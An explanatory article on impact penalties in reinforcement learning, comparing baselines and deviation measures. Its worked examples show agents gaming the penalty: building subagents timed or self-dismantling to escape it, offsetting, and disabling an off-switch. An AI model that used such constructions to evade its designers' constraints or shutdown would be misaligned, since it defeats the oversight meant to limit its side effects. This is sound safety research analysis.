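# Impact baselines and the subagents that can get around them

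## Impact penalties, baselines and subagents

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Designers can usually specify the task, but it is much harder to list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. An agent that maximises an incomplete reward has no reason to spare what the reward omits. An impact penalty is an attempt to cover all the omissions at once by penalising change in general.

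Measuring an agent's impact requires a reference state to compare the world with, called the baseline. Researchers have proposed several baselines, mostly because each one gave agents some new bad incentive. One problem remains, which is that an agent able to build a second agent, a subagent, may let it make the changes, and the penalty on the builder may miss them. Whether it does depends largely on the baseline. Three researchers have shaped the discussion: Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and Alex Turner, who began this work at Oregon State University.

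### Why penalise impact

Impact penalties are meant to address goals that look harmless but can become dangerous when a powerful system pursues them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI told to make paperclips, filter the spam in one account or cure one person's cancer. A weak system would probably do roughly what was intended. A very powerful one could seize the Earth's resources to make paperclips, shut down the internet to stop the spam, or kill the patient to get rid of the cancer. The standard remedy is to add exceptions to the goal, but the list of exceptions has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose requiring that the world with the AI switched on stay close to the world without it.

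Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give a more modest motive in *Conservative Agency*. They expect designers to specify the wrong reward, notice the mistake, and correct it. Correcting the reward is useless if a factory robot has already broken the expensive machine, so the agent should avoid actions that would prevent it from achieving other objectives later, including the correct one.

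Both arguments use change as a crude proxy for harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, defend this proxy by arguing that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large disturbance is more likely to hurt than help. They also give an example where the proxy fails. If a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of its waste, the controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

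Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each time step in a form that fits nearly all the proposals:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

The first term, r(s, a), is the task reward for taking action a in state s. In the penalty, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. Strictly, the penalty is computed from the state that follows the action, but the formula omits the time indices. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of deviation.

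The same paper uses two examples to show how β should balance the task reward against the penalty. The penalty should outweigh the small gain an agent gets from walking through a vase to save a few steps. But an agent asked to make an omelette must break eggs, so the task reward should be greater than the penalty for breaking them. Armstrong and Levinstein write the same structure as U = u − μR, where the task term u is bounded and the penalty R is unbounded, so that no amount of task success can make up for an enormous impact. They doubt that anyone can safely find the right μ by starting high and lowering it, because the agent may do nothing for a million settings and become dangerous at the next one.

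### Four baselines

Every baseline except the simplest needs a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing for one time step. N(s) is the state that follows from s after one no-op, and Nᵏ(s) is the state after k no-ops. The agent starts in s₀ and is now in sₜ. The four baselines below are for a deterministic world; in a world with chance, each becomes a probability distribution over states.

| Baseline | Comparison | What it depends on |
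|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | sₜ with s₀ | the state at switch-on |
| Inaction | sₜ with Nᵗ(s₀) | the state at switch-on and the time elapsed |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ with N(sₜ₋₁) | the previous state |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Nᵏ(sₜ) with Nᵏ⁺¹(sₜ₋₁), for k = 0, 1, 2, … | the previous state |

The starting-state baseline compares the current world with the world as it was when the agent was switched on. Krakovna and colleagues trace it to research on safe exploration, where a learning agent must remain able to return to its starting state. The baseline works if only the agent causes changes. In a world with other people and processes, the agent is also penalized for the changes they cause. Even the movement of a clock's hands counts as impact, as Turner and colleagues remark. This gives the agent an incentive to interfere, that is, to prevent changes that others or nature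 would have caused. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can keep the world as it was by taking the dish off the belt.

The inaction baseline compares the world with the state it would now be in had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal and no longer has a reason to interfere. The idea comes from Armstrong and Levinstein, who saw it as the most natural comparison rather than as a repair. Their version differs slightly from the one in the table. They imagine that the signal that switches the AI on runs through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the signal's arrival, impact is the difference between the world given X and the world given not-X, in which the AI never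 ran. Later authors replaced the world given not-X with one where the agent is present but takes only no-ops. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two versions can give different results, because the mere presence of an agent can affect its surroundings. Armstrong and Levinstein had seen this difficulty, and suggested sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running.

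The inaction baseline has its own problem, which is that it can encourage offsetting. An agent offsets when it undoes a change after collecting the reward for it, so that the measured impact falls. Suppose a robot earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have been destroyed if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The robot's best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a more harmful case, in which a system cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure.

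Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It compares the actual state with the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, at the step when it does so. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, and putting it back would bring a new penalty. Doing nothing is never penalized, as the authors intended. They also state the assumption behind each baseline. The starting-state baseline suits a world that is already in good order, and the inaction baseline suits one whose processes will bring about good order if left alone. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep readjusting things in response to the agent.

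A drawback of the stepwise baseline is that it gives an agent no reason to undo anything, including things it ought to undo. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, so the wind can knock over a vase in the hall. Once the agent has opened the door, the open door is part of the baseline. The no-op can also be a poor standard of harmlessness. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline already includes the crash.

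The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues find the same gap in an agent that can disable its own off-switch. If the only auxiliary reward is for staying on, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor γ = 0.996 used in their experiments. Inaction rollouts fix this by predicting what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The rollout baseline compares two such predictions, one from the actual state and one from the stepwise baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase down. Turner and colleagues compared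 the two rollouts at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues, in a revision of their 2018 paper that adopted the stepwise baseline, add up the differences over all later steps with decreasing weights.

For subagents, the last column of the table matters most. The agent cannot change s₀ or what would have followed from s₀ under inaction, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are fixed. The previous state sₜ₋₁, however, reflects everything the agent has done so far, including anything it has built.

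### Three ways of measuring deviation

A baseline only says which two states to compare. How to compare them is a separate choice, and a literal answer is useless. Every action shifts atoms, and those shifts spread until the two worlds differ almost everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe worlds coarsely, by a very large number of varied readings. Their samples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the approach twenty billion questions. If V is the full list of readings, one version of the penalty is

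R = max over v of | P(V = v given X) − P(V = v given not-X) |

or, in words, the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any complete set of readings. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, restate it as a distance between two lists of features, one for the actual state and one for the baseline state, so that it can go with any baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein are frank about a limit. An AI that had already taken control of the world could set the readings to whatever values it liked. The measure has to catch it earlier, on the way to that control, and this is why they ask for millions or billions of variables.

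Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, counts lost options instead of changed readings. The reachability of state y from state x, R(x; y), is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by its best route. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. The deviation is the average loss over all states z:

d(s; s′) = average over z of max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

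If γ = 0.9 and the agent could reach a state in two steps from the baseline but needs five from its current state, that state's reachability falls from 0.81 to 0.59, which adds 0.22 to the sum before averaging. If the agent has made the state unreachable, the full 0.81 is added. If the state is now closer, nothing is added. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so they gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. With relative reachability, each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable and increases the penalty.

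Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to measure impact and do not set the task. For each auxiliary reward i, let Vᵢ(s) be the most the agent could collect from state s if it pursued nothing else. Leaving aside the scaling that Turner and colleagues apply, the deviation is

d(s; s′) = average over i of | Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) |

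Suppose two auxiliary rewards are worth 10 and 4 from the baseline state and 7 and 9 from the actual state. The first falls by 3 and the second rises by 5, so the deviation, which is the average size of the changes, is 4. A measure that counted only losses would give 1.5. Turner and colleagues count gains too because an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than it could switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would let it escape correction without penalty. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people value. In the small grid worlds of their experiments, five randomly generated rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

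### Measuring the world or measuring the agent

Relative reachability and attainable utility are agent-indexed measures (much of the literature calls them "indexical"). In their formulas, "the best route" and "the most the agent could collect" refer specifically to the agent under the penalty. Twenty billion questions is a world-variable measure. It uses quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka, which is the same number no matter who altered it.

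The distinction matters a great deal with two agents but hardly shows with one, since whatever a single agent does to the world tends to alter what it can do next. If a second machine rearranges a warehouse, readings on the warehouse change by just as much as if the first machine had done the work, but the first machine's attainable utilities may not change at all. Conversely, a machine that loses an arm has disturbed almost nothing around it, yet its attainable utilities drop.

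Stuart Armstrong applies this contrast to subagents in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. He writes that under twenty billion questions, a subagent is no different from an extension of the agent's own body, because its changes still trigger the penalty. Under attainable utility, the penalty is roughly an instruction to the agent not to gain too much power. If the agent passes that instruction to a subagent word for word, the subagent must ensure that the *original agent* doesn't gain too much power, which is easy when that agent is cooperating.

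It is less clear how to classify relative reachability. Armstrong treats it, when paired with the inaction baseline, as an agent-independent distance between two states. Naiff and Goel class it as indexical. The definition supports Naiff and Goel, since a state counts as reachable only if this agent can reach it.

The baseline can also make a penalty refer to a particular agent. A stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, which is why Armstrong calls the stepwise penalty indexed. Krakovna replied to his post, asking him to separate the problems caused by the measure from those caused by the baseline, because his comparison had changed both at once. She suspected that even twenty billion questions would have the subagent problem if paired with a stepwise baseline. If she is right, using a measure that refers only to the world is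 not enough to prevent the problem.

### Subagents

A subagent, or successor, is an agent that another agent builds and that continues to act on its own. The builder chooses the subagent's goal and doesn't have to give it an impact penalty. Such delegation is now common in software. For example, *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent in Anthropic's coding tool assigning work to several others that run in parallel.

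This worry dates back to the first proposals for impact penalties. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact even if none did alone. Arbital credits Armstrong with a more specific case, in which two AIs share a task and each would take over all of it if the other stopped. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, and so rate its impact near zero, even though together they transform the world. A single agent can create the same situation by building its own backup.

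In his post, Armstrong asks separately whether an agent can build a subagent without triggering the penalty, and whether having one would then help it escape the penalty. Under twenty billion questions, he expects that the agent could build one, since assembling a machine need not change any of the chosen readings, but he thinks this generally wouldn't help it escape. Under attainable utility, building a subagent is harder because having one usually makes the agent more powerful. He still thinks a very capable agent would probably find a way, and the subagent would then help it escape the penalty.

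### A yard with four crates

A small invented example lets us calculate the penalties. A yard holds four crates, each in its proper place, and only the agent and whatever it builds can move them. Impact is measured by a world variable, the number of crates out of place. Because this measure stays the same throughout, any differences between the penalties come from the baselines alone.

At step 0 the agent builds a subagent without moving a crate. From step 1 onwards the agent takes only no-ops. The subagent moves one crate out of place at each of steps 1 to 4 and then stops. The agent gets the task reward whether it or the subagent moves the crates. The discount is 0.9, so a reward or penalty at step t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ.

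| Step | The agent | The subagent | Crates out of place afterwards | Discount weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | builds the subagent | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | no-op | moves a crate | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | no-op | moves a crate | 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | no-op | moves a crate | 3 | 0.729 |
| 4 | no-op | moves a crate | 4 | 0.6561 |

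## The view that a stepwise baseline stops measuring once a subagent exists

In the yard, the agent stands idle from step 1 onwards while the subagent moves the crates. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent avoids the penalty just by standing idle. Krakovna had suspected that this would work even with the "twenty billion questions" impact measure, and Armstrong (2020) proved her right in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*.

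At step t the penalty is d(sₜ; s′ₜ), where the baseline state s′ₜ = N(sₜ₋₁) is the state that follows sₜ₋₁ if the agent takes a no-op. If the agent does take a no-op, the actual state sₜ is also N(sₜ₋₁), so the penalty is d(sₜ; sₜ) = 0.

The proof requires only that the deviation measure is zero for two identical states, which is true of all the measures described so far. The air pressure in Dhaka is the same in both states, and so is every reachability and every attainable utility. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by adding variables or choosing better ones.

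A no-op stops only the agent, and the rest of the world carries on. Once the subagent exists, it is part of sₜ₋₁, so it acts in the baseline state just as it does in the actual one. Whether it moves a crate or demolishes the yard, the same change appears in both states. Armstrong notes one remaining restriction, that the subagent must leave the agent able to take no-ops.

The proof assumes a deterministic world. Armstrong notes in a footnote that in a random world, the penalty becomes a mixture of impact and the randomness of the environment. Suppose each of the subagent's attempts to move a crate succeeds half the time, and the penalty compares the actual number of crates out of place with the number expected under a no-op. After each attempt, the actual number is half a crate above or below the expected one. The penalty is therefore 0.5 whether or not the crate moved, so it gives no information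 about what the subagent did.

For a fair comparison in the original, deterministic yard, suppose that an agent working alone also waits until step 1 and then moves one crate per step. The actual number of crates out of place is then the same in both cases, and only the baselines differ.

| Step | Crates out of place | Baseline, agent moves them | Deviation | Baseline, subagent moves them | Deviation |
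|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The yard ends up in the same state whether the agent or the subagent moves the crates, but the deviations add up to 4 if the agent does it and to 0 if the subagent does. With the discount weights, the 4 becomes 3.10.

### The price of building

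If the agent does nothing after building the subagent, the penalty can apply only while the agent is building it. In the yard, building the subagent incurs no penalty, but under attainable utility, building a powerful new machine normally would.

When Turner first proposed attainable utility in 2018, he expected that creating a powerful successor would count as roughly the same impact as becoming one. Armstrong objected in the comments that the agent could design a subagent to pursue the task while keeping the penalty as small as possible, and could deliberately make the subagent impossible for it to control. Turner replied that the penalty would still apply, because the agent's attainable utilities would rise if it could take over the powerful newcomer and fall if it couldn't, since the newcomer would then get in its way.

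Armstrong then looked for a case in which they would neither rise nor fall. He imagined an agent whose first move is either to release a subagent or to do nothing, and which then observes the same things either way. At the time, Turner's measure used every computable utility function over the agent's actions and observations, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Swapping the names of the two moves turns each of these functions into another with a description of about the same length. The two moves must therefore get about the same penalty, even though releasing the subagent may transform the world.

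Turner already had a rule against such tricks, which he called intent verification. An action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects at its own task, compared with doing nothing, gets a penalty of 1.01. Since the whole task is worth at most 1, the agent never takes such an action. Armstrong doubted that the rule could distinguish honest caution from the release of a subagent, because a cautious plan also contains steps that set the task back. For example, a coffee-making robot that avoids crushing a baby gives up a little coffee. They did not settle this in that exchange. A reader of Armstrong's later post *Appendix* (2020), which describes how a subagent could become powerful, remarked that it resembled a comment they had left on Turner's proposal, so Armstrong may not have been the only one to see the problem that early.

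### Two idle turns

Armstrong's clearest answer to Turner is a small gridworld in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A robot moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three of the objects are parts that fit together into a second robot. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward, which is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button.

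The attainable utility of the red button depends on how quickly the agent could get it pressed. If the agent is d steps away and there is no other robot, the value is γᵈ. The agent starts 8 steps away, which at γ = 0.9 gives 0.430. A step towards the button would raise this to 0.478, for a penalty of 0.048 before the weight β is applied. Assembling the parts incurs no penalty, because the agent stays 8 steps from the button.

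The agent risks a penalty when it switches the second robot on. Suppose the agent has built it on the square to its south, which is one step closer to the red button. If the robot set off at once, it could arrive after d − 1 turns. Any robot's press counts, so the agent could now have the button pressed sooner than before. Its attainable utility would rise to γᵈ⁻¹, and the penalty would apply.

Armstrong's agent avoids this by programming the subagent, before attaching its legs, to do nothing for two turns and then follow whatever plan the agent has chosen for it. The wait means the subagent can't reach the red button before turn 2 + (d − 1) = d + 1. An agent that went straight for the button would get there at turn d, so the subagent can't speed up the press. It can't get in the way either, because the agent would be one step ahead by the time the subagent moved. The attainable utility is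 still γᵈ, the same as if the agent had done nothing, so switching the subagent on incurs no penalty. The agent then takes no-ops forever, and after two turns the subagent starts following its plan.

The trick works because attainable utility describes a hypothetical in which the agent stops what it is doing and goes for the red button. The subagent's program doesn't change what happens in that hypothetical. The agent never actually goes for the button, so the calculation never includes what the subagent does from its third turn onwards. This also answers Turner's dilemma, since the subagent neither helps nor hinders an agent that is pursuing the auxiliary reward.

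Armstrong extends the idea to any set of auxiliary rewards. Suppose the agent can build the subagent in a single action and let it see which policy the agent is following. The subagent watches the agent's next move. If the agent has started to pursue one of the auxiliary rewards for its own sake, the subagent dismantles itself, and the agent can then collect as much of that reward as if it had never built the subagent. If the agent does anything else, the subagent works on the task. Every attainable utility is calculated on the assumption that the agent pursues the corresponding auxiliary reward, so the subagent dismantles itself in all of these calculations but never in the actual world. The subagent doesn't need a plan that balances all the auxiliary rewards, since the agent can only pursue one at a time.

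This argument is less secure than the proof about no-ops. It shows that a suitable subagent, once finished, need not add to the penalty, but it leaves out the work of building one. Construction uses up resources, which would lower some attainable utilities, and the subagent would have to make up for the loss. The agent could also build the subagent somewhere that blocks the agent's own path. Armstrong says this is the part of his case most open to criticism. He supports it with worked examples and the fact that nobody has proved such a construction impossible. These make the worry reasonable, but they are far from a demonstration that it applies to an agent with thousands of auxiliary rewards.

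### When building pays

Even if building a subagent has no downside, an agent has no reason to build one unless it benefits. One commenter under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* pointed out that the argument assumes this benefit. The reply was that building the subagent has to increase the agent's reward minus its penalty, but doesn't have to improve both. An agent may accept a delayed reward if this removes the penalty.

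The yard shows how little it takes. Let each crate moved be worth a reward of r. An agent that does the work itself can start at step 0, and earns

(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)(r − β) = 3.439(r − β).

An agent that spends step 0 building earns the same rewards one step later with no penalty, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 3.439r = 3.095r. Building is better whenever β is more than a tenth of r. If building took five steps, the threshold would rise to (1 − 0.9⁵)r, or about 41% of r.

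Raising β therefore makes things worse. At β = 0.5r, the agent gets 1.72r by working alone and 3.10r by building a subagent. If β is greater than r, the agent won't touch a crate itself, as the designer hoped, but it still gets 3.10r by building a subagent.

The *Appendix* has a similar condition in a different gridworld. A robot must walk down a long corridor to a blue button, passing glowing squares that would give it the permanent ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so moving towards or away from a glowing square incurs a penalty. With a large enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always exactly two moves from the nearest glowing square. It can also stop and build a subagent beside it, which leaves that distance unchanged. The subagent then walks to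 a glowing square and teleports straight to the blue button. The robot gains by building as long as the walk would take three turns longer than the construction.

The building step may also incur some penalty. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, writes that showing that the subagent triggers a penalty isn't enough, because the penalty also has to be larger than the one for not building. Doing nothing forever would always incur a smaller penalty, but designers want the agent to do something, so they will set the penalty low enough to allow useful work. If building counted as much as moving one crate in the yard, the threshold for β would rise only from 10% to about 14% of r.

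### Delayed effects without a subagent

Krakovna accepts that the plain stepwise baseline fails here, but she doesn't think subagents are the reason. She replied to Armstrong that this baseline misses delayed effects of every kind, "no subagents needed", and that there is little point in testing it against subagents.

An agent that drops a vase from a tall building avoids the penalty in the same way as in the example of the vase on the conveyor belt. Suppose the fall takes three time steps and the deviation measure counts broken vases. The vase is still whole at the end of the step in which the agent lets go, and when it breaks later, it also breaks in the baseline state.

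The crates fit this description. Building the subagent at step 0 causes the changes at steps 1 to 4. The proof doesn't depend on the subagent's intelligence, so it would also work for a clockwork cart that pushed the crates along a track.

Her point is too broad for agent-indexed measures, though. If the agent has no way of catching the vase, an auxiliary reward for keeping it whole loses its value as soon as the agent lets go, so attainable utility penalizes the drop immediately. Relative reachability does the same, because every state with an intact vase has become unreachable. With a plain stepwise baseline, these measures miss delayed effects that the agent could still prevent, such as the breaking of a vase that it has put on a slow conveyor belt and could take off again. Unlike a falling vase, a subagent can respond to what the agent does next, so the agent can design it to dismantle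 itself when the agent pursues an auxiliary reward. That makes the subagent a delayed effect of this kind.

Still, Krakovna is right that the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts is easy to criticize. She wants the argument about subagents to address the version with rollouts, which are meant to catch delayed effects.

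## The view that inaction rollouts charge for what a subagent does later

Krakovna argues in reply to Armstrong that a subagent acts only because the agent built it, so a forecast made when the subagent is built should already include everything it does later. The rollout baseline supplies this forecast. If the penalty depends on it, the agent is penalized when it builds the subagent, and doing nothing afterwards no longer helps.

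### Averaging over an idle future

The forecast has no last step, so designers need a rule for adding up what it contains. Krakovna and colleagues use a quantity they call the rollout value. Let V be anything the deviation measure looks at, such as the number of crates out of place, the reachability of some state or the attainable utility of some auxiliary reward. The rollout value of a state s is

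RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ V(Nᵏ(s)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

where Nᵏ(s) is again the state after k no-ops. The factor γᵏ gives distant steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the weights add up to 1. RV(s) is therefore a weighted average of V over a future in which the agent does nothing more. A change of one unit that starts now and lasts forever counts as 1, and one that starts after k steps and then lasts counts as γᵏ. The deviation measure then compares the rollout values of the actual state and the baseline state, where it previously compared the values of V.

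The agent doesn't have to simulate an endless future to find this average. Taking the k = 0 term out of the sum leaves

RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γ RV(N(s))

so the agent can start from a state that no longer changes, where RV equals V, and work backwards one no-op at a time. (The paper prints this recursion with 1 − γ multiplying both terms, which doesn't agree with its own sum.)

Armstrong restates the rule in *(In)action rollouts* and adds a stricter variant. The original rule averages each rollout and then compares the averages, so a deviation in one direction can cancel a later deviation in the other. Suppose γ = 0.9 and some reading is 0.9 above the baseline after one no-op, 1 below it after two, and equal to it at all other times. The weighted deviations are +0.81 and −0.81, so the penalty is zero. The stricter variant compares the rollouts step by step and then averages the absolute differences,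 which gives a penalty of 0.162. The two rules agree whenever the deviation always has the same sign, as it does in the yard.

### The crates with rollouts

At step 0 in the yard, the agent either builds the subagent or takes a no-op. The table shows both rollouts from that step, where V is the number of crates out of place and γ = 0.9.

| No-ops after step 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
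| Crates out of place if the agent built | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Crates out of place if it did nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the average | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.590 in total |

The recursion gives the first average. Once all four crates are out of place, the rollout value is 4. One step earlier it is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9, and the three steps before that give 3.71, 3.44 and 3.10. The other average is 0, so the agent's penalty for building is 3.10.

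In both rollouts, the agent is idle while the rest of the world runs on. They differ only in the agent's action at step 0, so the subagent exists in one and not in the other. From step 1 onwards the agent actually takes no-ops, so both rollouts start from the same state and the penalty is zero, as Armstrong's proof requires. Rollouts penalize the agent at step 0 for the subagent's later work. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't apply at step 0 because the agent is doing something.

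An agent that moves the crates itself at steps 0 to 3 receives a penalty of 1 for each crate when it moves it, because the crate then stays out of place in one rollout and in place in the other. With discounting, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. The builder's penalty of 3.10 is exactly 0.9 times as much, only because the subagent starts one step later. An agent that worked alone but waited until step 1 would receive the same penalty as the builder.

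This removes the agent's reason to build a subagent. Without rollouts, building was the better choice whenever β was more than a tenth of r, the reward per crate. With them, the agent earns 3.44(r − β) by working alone and 3.10(r − β) by building, so working alone is better whenever r is greater than β. If β is greater, the agent leaves the crates untouched. At β = 0.5r, working alone earns 1.72r with or without rollouts, while rollouts reduce the return from building from 3.10r to 1.55r.

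The result depends on a good forecast of what no-ops lead to. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of this in their experiments, and their recursion assumes a deterministic world. However, an agent that designed its subagent is well placed to predict what it will do. The calculation also assumes that the subagent behaves the same way in the rollout as in the actual environment.

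### Subagents that earn no auxiliary reward

Counting crates is a world-variable measure. Rollouts give weaker protection when the measure is attainable utility, as Krakovna acknowledges in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Her example is one of Armstrong's gridworlds with a blue task button and a red auxiliary button. Even with rollouts, the agent there avoids a penalty for building a subagent if the auxiliary reward counts only the agent's own presses of the red button, or if the subagent never goes to that button. The agent is penalized for building only if presses by anyone count and the subagent presses the button, because the rollout after building then contains a press that the rollout without building lacks.

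A designer can remove the first of these escapes by rewarding the event instead of the agent's part in it, as Armstrong did in his illustrated gridworld. The other escape is harder to remove because the agent chooses the subagent's plan. Krakovna concludes that an agent can avoid the penalty only with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, which she thinks limits the problem.

As a remedy, she also proposes including an auxiliary reward that every subagent is bound to achieve, such as a reward for being in any state other than the one before the subagent existed. The rollout earns this reward if the agent builds a subagent, because it then contains at least one different state, but otherwise it stays in the original state and never earns it. Armstrong objected that the designer would first have to define a subagent in general, a problem he considers unsolvable. Krakovna replied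 that the designer only has to recognise the starting state, not classify the others.

She is right about that, but the remedy ignores how much damage the subagent does. At γ = 0.9, her auxiliary reward is worth 9 from the starting state, since the agent could leave it in one step, and 10 from any other state. Building a subagent therefore incurs a penalty of 1, whether the subagent goes on to move a single crate or flatten the yard. A step to the left incurs the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues had designed relative reachability to avoid this insensitivity.

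The remedy also requires a world that doesn't change on its own. If there is a clock on the wall, an idle agent leaves the starting state as soon as the hands move, so it earns the auxiliary reward by doing nothing, which Krakovna's own proposal rules out. Her example shows that a designer can penalize building a subagent without defining subagents. To make the penalty match the damage, however, the designer would need many auxiliary rewards, each responding to a particular change in the world, and the list would begin to resemble the "twenty billion questions" approach.

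### Building as the cheapest way to be useful

Armstrong's point that an agent may build a subagent even if doing so is penalized applies here too. In his reply to Krakovna, he adds that a subagent has much finer control over the auxiliary rewards than ordinary actions do, so building one may incur a lower penalty than almost anything else useful the agent could do. Krakovna agreed that the penalty for building a subagent should be compared with the penalties for other useful actions. She claimed only that building one doesn't avoid the penalty, since the penalty will reflect whatever impact the subagent has in the rollouts.

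They also agree on how rollouts affect the baseline. If the agent builds a subagent and then idles, the only comparison that matters is the one at the building step, between the world with the subagent and the world if the agent had done nothing from that moment on. This is the inaction baseline, except that it starts when the agent builds the subagent rather than when the designers switch the agent on. Armstrong points out that the agent has slightly more control than under a true inaction baseline, because it chooses the starting moment.

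An agent may favor this switch because of what Krakovna calls the "winding road" problem. On a road where doing nothing leads to a crash, a rollout baseline penalizes the agent every time it steers to stay on the road, but the inaction baseline does not.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A car is parked at the start of a winding road, and the deviation measure is the absolute change in the number of wrecked cars. Once the car is moving, a single step without steering wrecks it. γ is again 0.9.

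- Setting off costs 0.9, because the rollout now contains a wreck one step later.
- Each turn of the wheel costs 0.1. Without it the wreck happens at once, for a rollout value of 1, and with it the wreck happens one step later, for a rollout value of 0.9.
- Braking to a halt at the end costs 1, because it removes the wreck from the rollout altogether.

With discounting, these penalties add up to 1.8 for a drive of any length. An agent that sets off and lets the car crash gets only the 0.9 penalty for setting off, half the careful driver's total. Under an inaction baseline, the careful driver gets no penalty, since the car is intact whether the agent drives it carefully or does nothing. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize steering and braking, but it would still give the careful driver a penalty of 0.9 for a crash that never happens.

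Now suppose that the agent builds an autopilot while the car is still parked, and then idles. The rollout contains a safe drive from beginning to end, so building the autopilot incurs no penalty, and the agent avoids a penalty of 1.8 by delegating. This is the kind of case Armstrong had in mind, where building a subagent incurs a smaller penalty than any other way of doing the job. The autopilot does no harm here, and the mistake is penalizing careful driving. But the agent has the same incentive to delegate any task that needs steady correction, including tasks where the designers would prefer it to stay under a step-by-step penalty. Krakovna calls this a general issue with inaction rollouts and says that it needs fixing.

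Lindner and colleagues make a similar complaint, using the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but not the landing, because the agent can take no further action during the rollout. They suggest rollouts that follow another policy, such as the agent's current one. Another option is to replace the no-op with a default that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always possible.

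### Paying once

A rollout baseline penalizes the agent for the subagent's whole plan at the building step. Stopping the subagent later doesn't cancel any of that penalty, and it adds a new one. Suppose the subagent has moved two crates, and at step 3 the agent switches it off before it can move a third. Two crates then stay out of place forever, for a rollout value of 2. Had the agent done nothing, three and then four crates would have been out of place, for a rollout value of 3.9. The agent therefore gets a penalty of 1.9, before discounting, for halving the damage. A measure that counted only increases in misplaced crates would remove this second penalty but would still not offset the first.

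The same fault occurs without subagents. In the example of the front door, rollouts penalize the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Based on this case, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing with inaction from the start instead of step by step, because the agent then has a reason to close the door. In the yard, this would also give the agent a reason to switch the subagent off, since two misplaced crates would incur a smaller penalty at every later step than four.

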